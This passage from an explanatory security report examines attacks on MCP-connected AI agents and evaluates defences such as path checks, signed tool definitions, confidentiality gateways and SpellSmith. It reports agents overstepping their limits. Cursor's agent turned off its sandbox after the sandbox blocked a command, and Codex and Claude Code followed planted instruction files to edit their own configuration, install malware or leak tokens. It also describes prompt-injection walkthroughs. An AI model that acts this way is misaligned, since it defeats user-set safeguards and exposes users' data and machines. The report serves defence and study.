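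The attacker needs no account with the company. The record's score of 7.4 out of 10 is based on an attacker who has no privileges but depends on some action by a user, presumably the employee's question. The score also reflects high harm to confidentiality and none to integrity, so the attacker can read data but not change it. This fits the tools in Kong's documentation, which list and retrieve information. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55525 · Kong · Kong Konnect Mcp Server* (2026) identifies the missing check as validation of the content the server returned to the model.

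How much an attacker could read depended on the token. Kong instructs users to give the server one access token, which all its tools share. In its launch announcement, Kong promoted the server as a way for anyone with credentials to see APIs, their usage and their configuration across every team. The official record confirms the injection and the unintended requests, but it doesn't mention shared or overly broad credentials, so it doesn't establish how much any company's token exposed. The record's title mentions "credential exposure", but the record doesn't explain what leaked. One possible source is an option that makes the plugin-listing tool return raw plugin configurations.

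Kong's documentation describes typed tool parameters, some with narrow limits, although the record classifies the flaw as improper input validation. A time range must be one of six values, and a traffic query can return at most 1,000 results. An agent following an injected instruction can request seven days of traffic and 1,000 results without breaking either rule. The harmful input was in the data that the tool returned, and an output schema wouldn't have kept instructions out of free-text fields. Because input validation flaws can involve returned data as well as arguments, the share of flaws that He and colleagues trace to insufficient input validation doesn't show how many a stricter input schema would prevent.

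A researcher at Noma Security found the flaw, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-13341* (2026). Nobody appears to have reported a real attack, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-13341* listed no evidence of exploitation in November 2026. Kong has since deprecated this server and directs users to a remote one.

### The trust between programs on one machine

Developers often run small web services on their own computers, at an address called localhost that other machines normally can't reach. Some of these services accept local requests without a login. A browsing agent makes this risky because it opens strangers' pages on the same computer.

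Microsoft demonstrated the problem in 2026 with AutoJack, an attack on AutoGen Studio, which is an interface for building prototype agents with Microsoft's AutoGen framework. A developer asks an agent to summarise a web page. The agent's browser opens the page, and a script on it connects to AutoGen Studio on localhost. The script sends settings for a new MCP server, including the command that starts it, and AutoGen Studio runs the command under the developer's account. In the demonstration, the command opened the calculator.

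The attacker starts with a web page and ends up able to run programs as the developer. The model only has to open the page, not follow instructions there or write a tool call, so training it to resist prompt injection wouldn't stop the script.

Microsoft identifies three weaknesses in AutoGen Studio. It ran any command it received. It also exempted its MCP connections from the usual login check, because the developers expected the code for those connections to do its own check, which they never added. Finally, it accepted requests only from local *origins* (the origin is the site that the requesting page came from), but Microsoft argues that pages in the agent's browser pass this test because the browser runs on the same machine.

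That argument is incomplete because a browser normally sets the origin based on where a page came from, so a page from an outside site should fail the test wherever the browser runs. The demonstration took place on one workstation, and a page served from that workstation might have passed. A program that an agent runs outside a browser can report any origin. The demonstration is therefore stronger evidence for the other two weaknesses than for an attack from an arbitrary website.

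The settings that AutoGen Studio received already had a defined structure, with a command and a list of arguments. As with the launch commands in OX Security's report, checking that the command was a string did not limit which program the command could start. A fixed list of complete commands, enforced by AutoGen Studio, would have blocked the demonstration, as would requiring a login. The maintainers removed the exemption from login checks and stopped accepting server settings in the connection address.

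Few people were exposed to AutoJack. Microsoft inspected the published AutoGen Studio package and found none of the vulnerable MCP code, so only developers who had built AutoGen Studio from its main branch before the fix were at risk. Elsewhere in its post, Microsoft attributes the login exemption to the published package, which conflicts with the inspection. The inspection is more convincing because it covered all 55 Python files.

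GitLab's *GHSA-wvr4-3wq4-gpc5* (2026) describes a simpler version of the flaw in MCP Connect, a published bridge package that starts local servers on request. It required no login by default, so anyone who could reach it over the network could name a program for it to run, without needing a browsing agent.

Finished products have also failed to keep web content away from the rest of the computer. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes flaws that the security company Forever Security reported in the browsers inside five coding assistants. In Cursor, the agent asked the user to approve a command hidden in a web page, which took one keypress. When Cursor's sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs) blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page contained no instruction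 to do so. Cursor fixed its flaw on 1 October.

In Codex and VS Code, clicking a link to a file in a malicious project could let that file read the rest of the disk. Neither product had a fix by 29 October. Microsoft declined Forever's report because VS Code asks developers whether they trust a project. A Forever researcher replied that everyone agrees to the prompt because the assistant is unusable otherwise. None of these flaws depends on MCP, so stricter tool schemas wouldn't fix them.

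### The host's power to add servers

A host starts local servers by running commands from its configuration. An attacker who adds an entry to that configuration can therefore run code again in later sessions without deceiving the model each time.

Forever Security found an attempt to do this on a customer's computer. Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) dates the company's report to 22 October 2026. The customer's Downloads folder contained a file called `AGENTS.md`, the usual name for instructions to coding agents. It directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to install a malicious JavaScript package named `function-color`. Forever's software blocked the installation.

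The researchers tested the file on isolated virtual machines. When they started Codex in the Downloads folder and gave it any task, it first added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and then installed the package. That configuration applies to the whole computer, so later sessions loaded the attacker's server in every folder.

Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026). Most of these tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The instructions' length and dull tone seem to have mattered, since Codex refused a short request to install a package but followed a 13-kilobyte document that resembled ordinary engineering guidelines.

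The attacker only needs to get a text file into a folder where the user starts an agent. Browsers usually save downloads to one folder without asking, so a web page can put a file there without a click. Forever showed that this works, but nobody knows how the file reached the customer's computer. Codex follows an `AGENTS.md` file only in trusted folders, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there.

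The operating system asks for approval before running a downloaded program, but it doesn't treat a text file as a program. Codex apparently had no equivalent check before it acted on the file and registered a new server. A stricter tool schema would not have helped, because Codex changed its own configuration instead of sending a harmful argument to an MCP tool. A list of approved servers could have blocked the registration if Codex couldn't edit the list.

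Claude Code was harder to deceive. The researchers wrote a different file with instructions to send its model requests through their server, and it complied about half the time. Each request contained the user's login token, which let them take over the account. This attack redirected the agent's requests instead of registering an MCP server, but it also relied on the agent editing its own settings.

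A code repository can get a server started without manipulating the model. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the security company Adversa AI demonstrated this with Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. All four tools ask whether the user trusts the project and default to "yes". If the user presses Enter, the tool starts any server the project defines before the model does anything.

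The user at least gets a prompt in that case. When Claude Code runs automatically to test proposed changes, it can't show one, so an outside contributor's change could start a program with access to the project's deployment keys. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that some coding agents also keep trusting a project after its configuration changes. An attacker could then wait for the user to approve a harmless version before adding the malicious server.

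Agents can register dangerous servers without an attacker's involvement. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes research by Glow Labs into sessions where agents installed or suggested deprecated servers. In one session, a developer asked for a GitHub server, and the agent chose an archived one over the server that GitHub maintains. Another archived server, for controlling a browser, has a flaw that its maintainers don't plan to fix. The flaw lets an injected prompt start any program on the machine, so a developer who approves web browsing also allows the attacker's program to run.

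### The five paths compared

| Authority misused | Main case | Attacker starts with | Attacker gains | Missing check | Demonstration or attack | Would tighter types stop it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another server's tools | Trail of Bits | A server the user has connected | Influence over commands that run as the user | The host doesn't limit which tools a description affects | Demonstration | Only if the shell tool allowed just a few fixed commands |
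| An earlier user's login | Huang and colleagues | A way to call a server that someone else has authorized | The earlier user's access | The server doesn't connect the authorization to its caller | Code analysis and local tests | No |
| The server's own credentials | Kong Konnect | A way to put text in analytics data | Data that the server's token can read | The server doesn't validate the text it returns | Research finding; no known attack | No |
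| Trust between local programs | AutoJack | A web page that the agent opens | The ability to run programs as the developer | No login, and no limit on commands | Demonstration on unreleased code | Yes, with a fixed list of complete commands |
| The host's power to add servers | Forever Security | A text file in a folder where the agent runs | Code that runs again in later sessions | No separate approval for the new server | Real attempt, which Forever blocked | Only with a list of approved servers that the agent can't edit |

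These cases show that each kind of escalation is possible but not how often it happens. Only one of the five main cases involved a real attacker, but the other paths are not necessarily rarer in practice, because victims may never discover an attack. For example, if an attacker misuses a server's genuine Slack token, Slack receives a valid request from a known account. OffSeq likewise warns that a lack of exploitation reports in its records is not evidence of safety.

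Success rates don't reveal frequency either. Forever's researchers, like those who built the benchmarks, put an attack into every test.

Some figures from real use come from selected groups, so they aren't overall frequencies. Glow Labs reviewed only sessions that involved a deprecated server and found that in 98% of them the agent had apparently supplied the server's name from its training data. This doesn't show how often agents install deprecated servers. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* reports that half the customers of Forever, a security company, sometimes run an agent in the Downloads folder. Those customers could be exposed to a malicious file there, but the figure doesn't measure how many had one.

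The cases may also be unrepresentative. Several come from companies that sell security software for agents, which have more reason to publish dramatic attacks than to report finding none. To estimate how often attacks occur, researchers would need a random sample of ordinary users' agent sessions. They would have to record how many sessions contained planted instructions, how many agents followed them, and whether the attacker gained new access.

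## Defences and the evidence for them

The attacks described so far exploit different failures, so no single defence stops them all. A path check on Ana's notes server protects her login key but does not stop a malicious weather server. A signature on a tool definition identifies its publisher, but the tool's code can still be unsafe. Researchers have tested some defences against attacks, while other defences are only designs with prototype code.

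### Strict schemas and path checks

The most direct fix for the bare-string version of `read_note` is to narrow its schema and have the server enforce it. The pattern used earlier rejected some of Ana's real notes, such as `notes/Q3_plan.txt`. This version accepts capital letters and underscores, and adds a maximum length:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "path": {
      "type": "string",
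      "pattern": "^notes/[A-Za-z0-9_-]+[.]txt$",
      "maxLength": 100
    }
  },
  "required": ["path"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A schema constrains only the text of the path, so it can't detect a link from `monday.txt` to Ana's login key. The server therefore has to resolve the path, which means following any links to find the real file, and then test whether that file is inside the permitted folder. In Python, the developer could write:

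```python
from pathlib import Path

NOTES = Path("/home/ana/notes").resolve()

def read_note(path):
    target = (NOTES.parent / path).resolve()
    if not target.is_relative_to(NOTES):
        raise ValueError("That file is outside the notes folder")
    return target.read_text()
```

Testing the path before resolving it would miss the link. Testing only whether the resolved path begins with the text `/home/ana/notes` would also admit `/home/ana/notes-old/diary.txt`, which is in another folder. The function `is_relative_to` rejects that path because it compares whole folder names.

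| Call | Bare string | New schema | New schema and path check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `/home/ana/.ssh/id_rsa` | Returns the key | Rejects | Rejects |
| `notes/monday.txt`, a link to the key | Returns the key | Returns the key | Rejects |
| `notes/salaries.txt`, which an injected instruction requests | Returns the salaries | Returns the salaries | Returns the salaries |
| `notes/2026/plan.txt`, which Ana wants | Returns the plan | Rejects | Rejects |

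The pattern makes the tool less flexible. It rejects the call for `notes/2026/plan.txt`, a harmless note, because the path includes a subfolder. For a file tool, most of the protection comes from the path check in the code, so the developer could loosen the pattern to allow a subfolder and every call would still stay inside the notes folder.

Neither measure protects the salaries, because the path is valid and the file is in the right folder. The path check also has a small gap, since someone who can edit the folder might swap in a link between the check and the read. Running the server under an account that can't open the login key would protect the key even then.

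The best evidence for server-side checks comes from Shi and colleagues' study of 41 repairs to real software, 37 of which worked. Nineteen repairs made the implementation safer, 17 sanitised the input, three removed the feature and two isolated the environment. These records don't show how many of the flaws a stricter schema alone would have prevented.

### Limits that the client sets for each call

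Ana can't tell from outside whether a server makes these checks. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would give her client this information and let it set limits on each call. The paper's example is a tool called `write_file`, which takes a path as a bare string. Its description mentions only writing a file, but the tool also reports the size of the text to an outside service.

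The system works as follows:

1. The tool's developer wraps each operation that affects files or the network in a small sandbox, which takes a policy as an argument.
2. A program analyses the tool's code, lists its effects, and checks whether any of them bypass the sandboxes.
3. The server sends this list to the client when they connect.
4. Before each call, the client compares the list with the user's policy. It either blocks the call or sends a policy along with it, such as permission to write only in the project folder.
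5. The sandbox refuses any operation that the policy doesn't allow.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on three coding tasks, each with an intended and a harmful version. They recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's smaller Claude models and replayed the sessions under four kinds of protection.

| Protection | Intended versions allowed (of 3) | Harmful versions blocked (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
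| None | 3 | 0 |
| One sandbox with a fixed policy | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 | 3 |

The perfect score comes from only six cases, and the researchers supplied a suitable policy for each prompt. In one task, the two versions differed only in whether a file due for publication contained a secret key. The system blocked the harmful version because its policy was already written to account for the key. The test shows that the system can enforce a good policy, but it doesn't show that a user or a model could write one.

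The prototype analyses only servers written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyse. The client also needs proof that the server is running the analysed code. The full design would get this proof from security hardware, which the prototype doesn't include.

### Signed tool definitions

A server's developer can change a tool after a user approves it, and another developer can copy the tool's name and schema. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) propose the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI), in which publishers sign each tool definition with a private key. The user's client would verify the signature with the publisher's public key and store the approved version, along with a hash of its content.

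If the developer of `read_note` later replaced the pattern with a bare string, the hash would change and the client would ask Ana to approve the tool again. A stored hash would reveal the change even without a signature. The signature adds evidence of who made the change and stops an impostor from passing off a copy as the original publisher's tool.

A valid signature doesn't show that a tool behaves well. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a wallpaper tool whose publisher changes the server's code weeks after the user approves the tool. The tool then searches the user's documents and uploads some of them, while its version number stays the same. To address this, ETDI includes a hash of the server's API contract, which describes its interface, in the signed definition. But the attack could still succeed, because the new code could upload documents without changing the interface, and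 because the publisher supplies the hash.

Bhatt and colleagues also use "tool poisoning" to mean impersonating a trusted tool, which ETDI does address. But ETDI wouldn't stop a publisher from signing a definition that contains a prompt injection. The signature would be valid, though Ana might notice the injection when she approved the tool.

Besides signatures, the proposal includes a separate policy engine that could judge each call by its tool, action, target and context. Rules could also restrict which tools may follow one another, for example by stopping an agent from emailing a customer after it reads the salaries. Someone would have to write these rules, and Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that every component must reliably consult the engine. They have published prototype code but report no experiments, so it is unknown how well ETDI works or how often it would interrupt users for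 approval.

### Admitting servers and limiting their tools

A host normally accepts all of a server's tools when it connects. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) separates the decision to connect to a server from the decision to accept its tools. The server publishes a signed statement of its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle. Before the first tool call, the host verifies the signature and checks that the operator trusts the signer to vouch for that level of sensitivity. The host then permits only the tools on a closed list for that server.

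Metere's main example is Google's Gmail server. The list of allowed tools includes ones for searching messages and creating drafts, but none called `delete_everything`. If an injected instruction makes the model request that tool, the host refuses before anything reaches the network. An attacker could still get the agent to write a misleading draft.

Unlike ETDI, this system is already used in agent software from Metere's company, Enclawed. It passed all 48 of the company's tests. A language model also generated 27,025 different disguised tool names and 14,378 forged statements, and the software rejected every one. These rejections add little evidence, because the host compares names exactly, so any other name fails, and the model couldn't produce a valid signature without a trusted signer's key. A smaller set of attacks, also written by a language model, was more useful because it exposed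 a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a signed statement belonged to the address that presented it.

Metere says that the system doesn't stop an admitted server from misusing its permitted tools, inspect the content that passes through them, or detect later changes to their definitions. Suppose Ana's host permits `get_forecast`, and the weather server later adds the required parameter `todays_appointments`. The tool's name is still on the list, so the host allows the call.

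Adoption is another limit. Google publishes no signed statement for its Gmail server, so Enclawed relies on a signed description of its own connector instead. In the open edition of the software, a server that fails the check triggers only a warning, and the host can still proceed.

### Narrow credentials

In the GitHub attack, one key gave the agent access to both the public repository and the private ones. Ntousakis (2026) notes in a master's thesis, *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, that the key's privileges determine what the server can reach. If the owner gives the server a key for only the public repository, GitHub will refuse requests for private files, regardless of what the model has read or how the server's schemas define a repository name.

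Ntousakis recommends applying the same principle to the environment a server runs in. A tool that only adds numbers needs neither the network nor the file system, so its container should block both. This limits the damage even if the tool's author is malicious.

The thesis doesn't measure how many attacks narrow credentials would prevent, but their protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The main weakness of narrow credentials is that some tasks need broad access. If Ana asks her agent to compare a public project with a private one, the credential must open both, and the agent can also use it when following an injected instruction. Separate credentials for each server also don't stop the model from copying private text it read through one server into a message it sends through another.

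### Gateways that follow confidential data

Ntousakis proposes SAMOS, a gateway that handles the calls to every server, records what an agent has already read, and uses that record to check the agent's next call. A developer or administrator gives each tool two confidentiality labels, each high or low, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. The gateway also keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each tool call.

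Ntousakis applies SAMOS to the GitHub attack:

1. The user asks the agent to deal with the issues in a public repository.
2. The agent calls `list_issues`, and the gateway marks the session as low.
3. One issue tells the agent to read all the author's repositories and add personal information to the public project's README file.
4. The agent requests a file from a private repository, which has the label high. The gateway blocks the request because the session is low.

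The gateway stops the attack before the model reads any private data, and it doesn't have to recognise the injection. But the same rule would block a developer who needs a private design document to fix a public issue.

The case also depends on a distinction between public and private repositories that the GitHub server doesn't make. Its `get_file_contents` tool can read both, so one label can't describe it. Ntousakis suggests that the tool could report the confidentiality of each file it returns, or the developer could split it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. Splitting it works only if `get_public_file` refuses private repositories; otherwise an injected instruction could make the agent use it to read one.

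Two labels are also too few to prevent some harms. Ana's invoices for two customers might both be labelled high, and the gateway would have no label showing that neither customer should receive the other's. SAMOS also assumes that the tools are not malicious. A malicious server could send data directly to its owner, without another call through the gateway. SAMOS starts a session whenever a client connects, but MCP dropped protocol sessions in July 2026, so a gateway would need its own way to decide which calls belong together.

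The GitHub case, which the thesis describes as a validation of SAMOS, is a step-by-step explanation of one attack. Ntousakis reports no success rate, no count of legitimate tasks blocked and no measurement of delay.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) describes a gateway that tries to keep sensitive text from the model by replacing each sensitive value with an opaque handle. For example, the model might receive a code in place of a salary, so a prompt injection couldn't make it repeat the figure. A separate check authorizes each action at the point where it takes effect. Handles suit tasks that only move data from one place to another, but they are harder to use when the user wants a summary of the text itself.

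### SpellSmith and the model's own judgement

SpellSmith, the defence that Shi and colleagues developed, leaves the server's code alone and tries to stop the model from making the harmful call. It has three parts:

- *Risk identification* uses the tool's name, description and schema to estimate which sensitive operations the tool performs and which parameters could carry an attacker's input.
- *Description rewriting* adds a warning about those risks, with rules on which requests to refuse.
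- *Reflection* asks the model to reconsider before each call whether the tool and arguments fit the user's request, whether the user seems authorized, and whether the arguments could trigger one of the risks.

For Markdownify's `webpage-to-markdown`, the new description might warn that `url` can lead to an internal page and tell the model to refuse private network addresses.

Shi and colleagues wrote 792 malicious prompts based on the 53 flaws in their dataset. The prompts covered 130 tools on 45 servers and used ten known strategies for getting around a model's safety training. All the tests used one model, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The table gives the percentage of prompts that succeeded at least once and the number of prompts, calculated from that percentage.

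| Text added to the tool descriptions | Without reflection | With reflection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.89% (506) | 3.16% (25) |
| General warning about taint-style flaws | 28.41% (225) | 1.52% (12) |
| Warning about the wrong flaw | 12.75% (101) | 0.51% (4) |
| SpellSmith's warning | 9.09% (72) | 0.13% (1) |

With the full defence, only one of the 792 prompts succeeded. Most of the improvement came from reflection, which reduced the number of successful prompts from 506 to 25 without any change to the descriptions.

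Specific warnings about the wrong flaw worked better than a general warning about the right kind, so identifying the risk accurately can't explain the whole effect. A specific warning may make GPT-4o more cautious about the tool in general, in which case it may also refuse legitimate calls. Shi and colleagues report no results for harmless tasks, and a model that refused every call would score 0% on their test.

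The prompts represent an attacker who controls the user's input. In many of the attacks described earlier, the user's request is innocent and the harmful instruction comes from a file, a web page or a tool result. Reflection might help against those attacks, because it compares the call with what the user asked for, but this experiment doesn't test them. It also doesn't include prompts written to defeat the reflection step.

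SpellSmith assumes that the server is trustworthy. It identifies risks from tool descriptions, which a malicious server can make misleading. Such a server can also misuse harmless-looking arguments after receiving them. Even with a trustworthy server, the model may miss a dangerous call, such as one with an ordinary-looking web address that leads to an internal machine.

Finally, the flaw remains in the server's code, so an attacker who can call the server directly bypasses the defence. The paper claims that SpellSmith is about as effective as repairing the code, but its experiments don't include repaired servers for comparison. SpellSmith could reduce the risk while users wait for a patch, but the server's code still needs to be repaired.

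### Which component can enforce each defence

Rostamzadeh and colleagues sort 49 attacks by the part of the system that should stop them first, and name a second part as a fallback. For a tool that turns malicious after approval, the registry should act first, with the host as the fallback. The registry can inspect the tool's definition and publisher, but the harmful behaviour may appear only when the tool runs.

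They then judged which attacks each of 13 existing defences could cover. The table's coverage column gives the best score any one defence achieved, and the last column gives examples of suitable defences.

| Component | Attacks it should stop first | Highest coverage by one defence | Suitable defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model provider | 9 | 44% | Training models to refuse harmful calls |
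| Host | 13 | 38% | Lists of permitted tools; reflection before a call |
| Client | 11 | 36% | Checks on signatures and changed definitions |
| Server | 6 | 50% | Path checks; sandboxes |
| Network connection | 4 | 50% | Encryption; authentication of both ends |
| Registry | 6 | 100% | Checks on who published a server |

Where a defence is placed matters because each component has different information. Only the server can work out where a path on its own disk leads. The host, or a gateway that all calls pass through, can compare calls to different servers, which no single server can do.

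The percentages are less reliable than the placement because Rostamzadeh and colleagues assessed whether each defence was in a position to handle an attack, not whether it would work. Fewer than half of the scanner alerts that Chen and colleagues checked by hand were correct, so a scanner could count as covering an attack and still perform poorly against it.

Their results are also inconsistent. In the summary, ToolHive, a system for deploying MCP servers, covers all six registry attacks, but in the attack-by-attack table no defence does. According to the text, only one defence covers any network attacks, but the summary lists three. The conclusion that the network connection is poorly protected is still plausible, since ten of the 13 defences score zero on network attacks. The claim that registries are underprotected is harder to reconcile with ToolHive's 100% registry coverage in the summary.

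The taxonomy makes the client primarily responsible for mismatches between a tool's schema and its code. The attack-by-attack table lists two defences for this problem, MCIP-Guardian and MCP-Guard, yet the summary gives both 0% for the client. A client can't find such a mismatch by reading the published schema alone. The code analysis that Adam and colleagues propose would also give it a list of the tool's effects. If `read_note` still had its old `delete` option, that list should include the ability to delete files, even if the schema didn't mention it.
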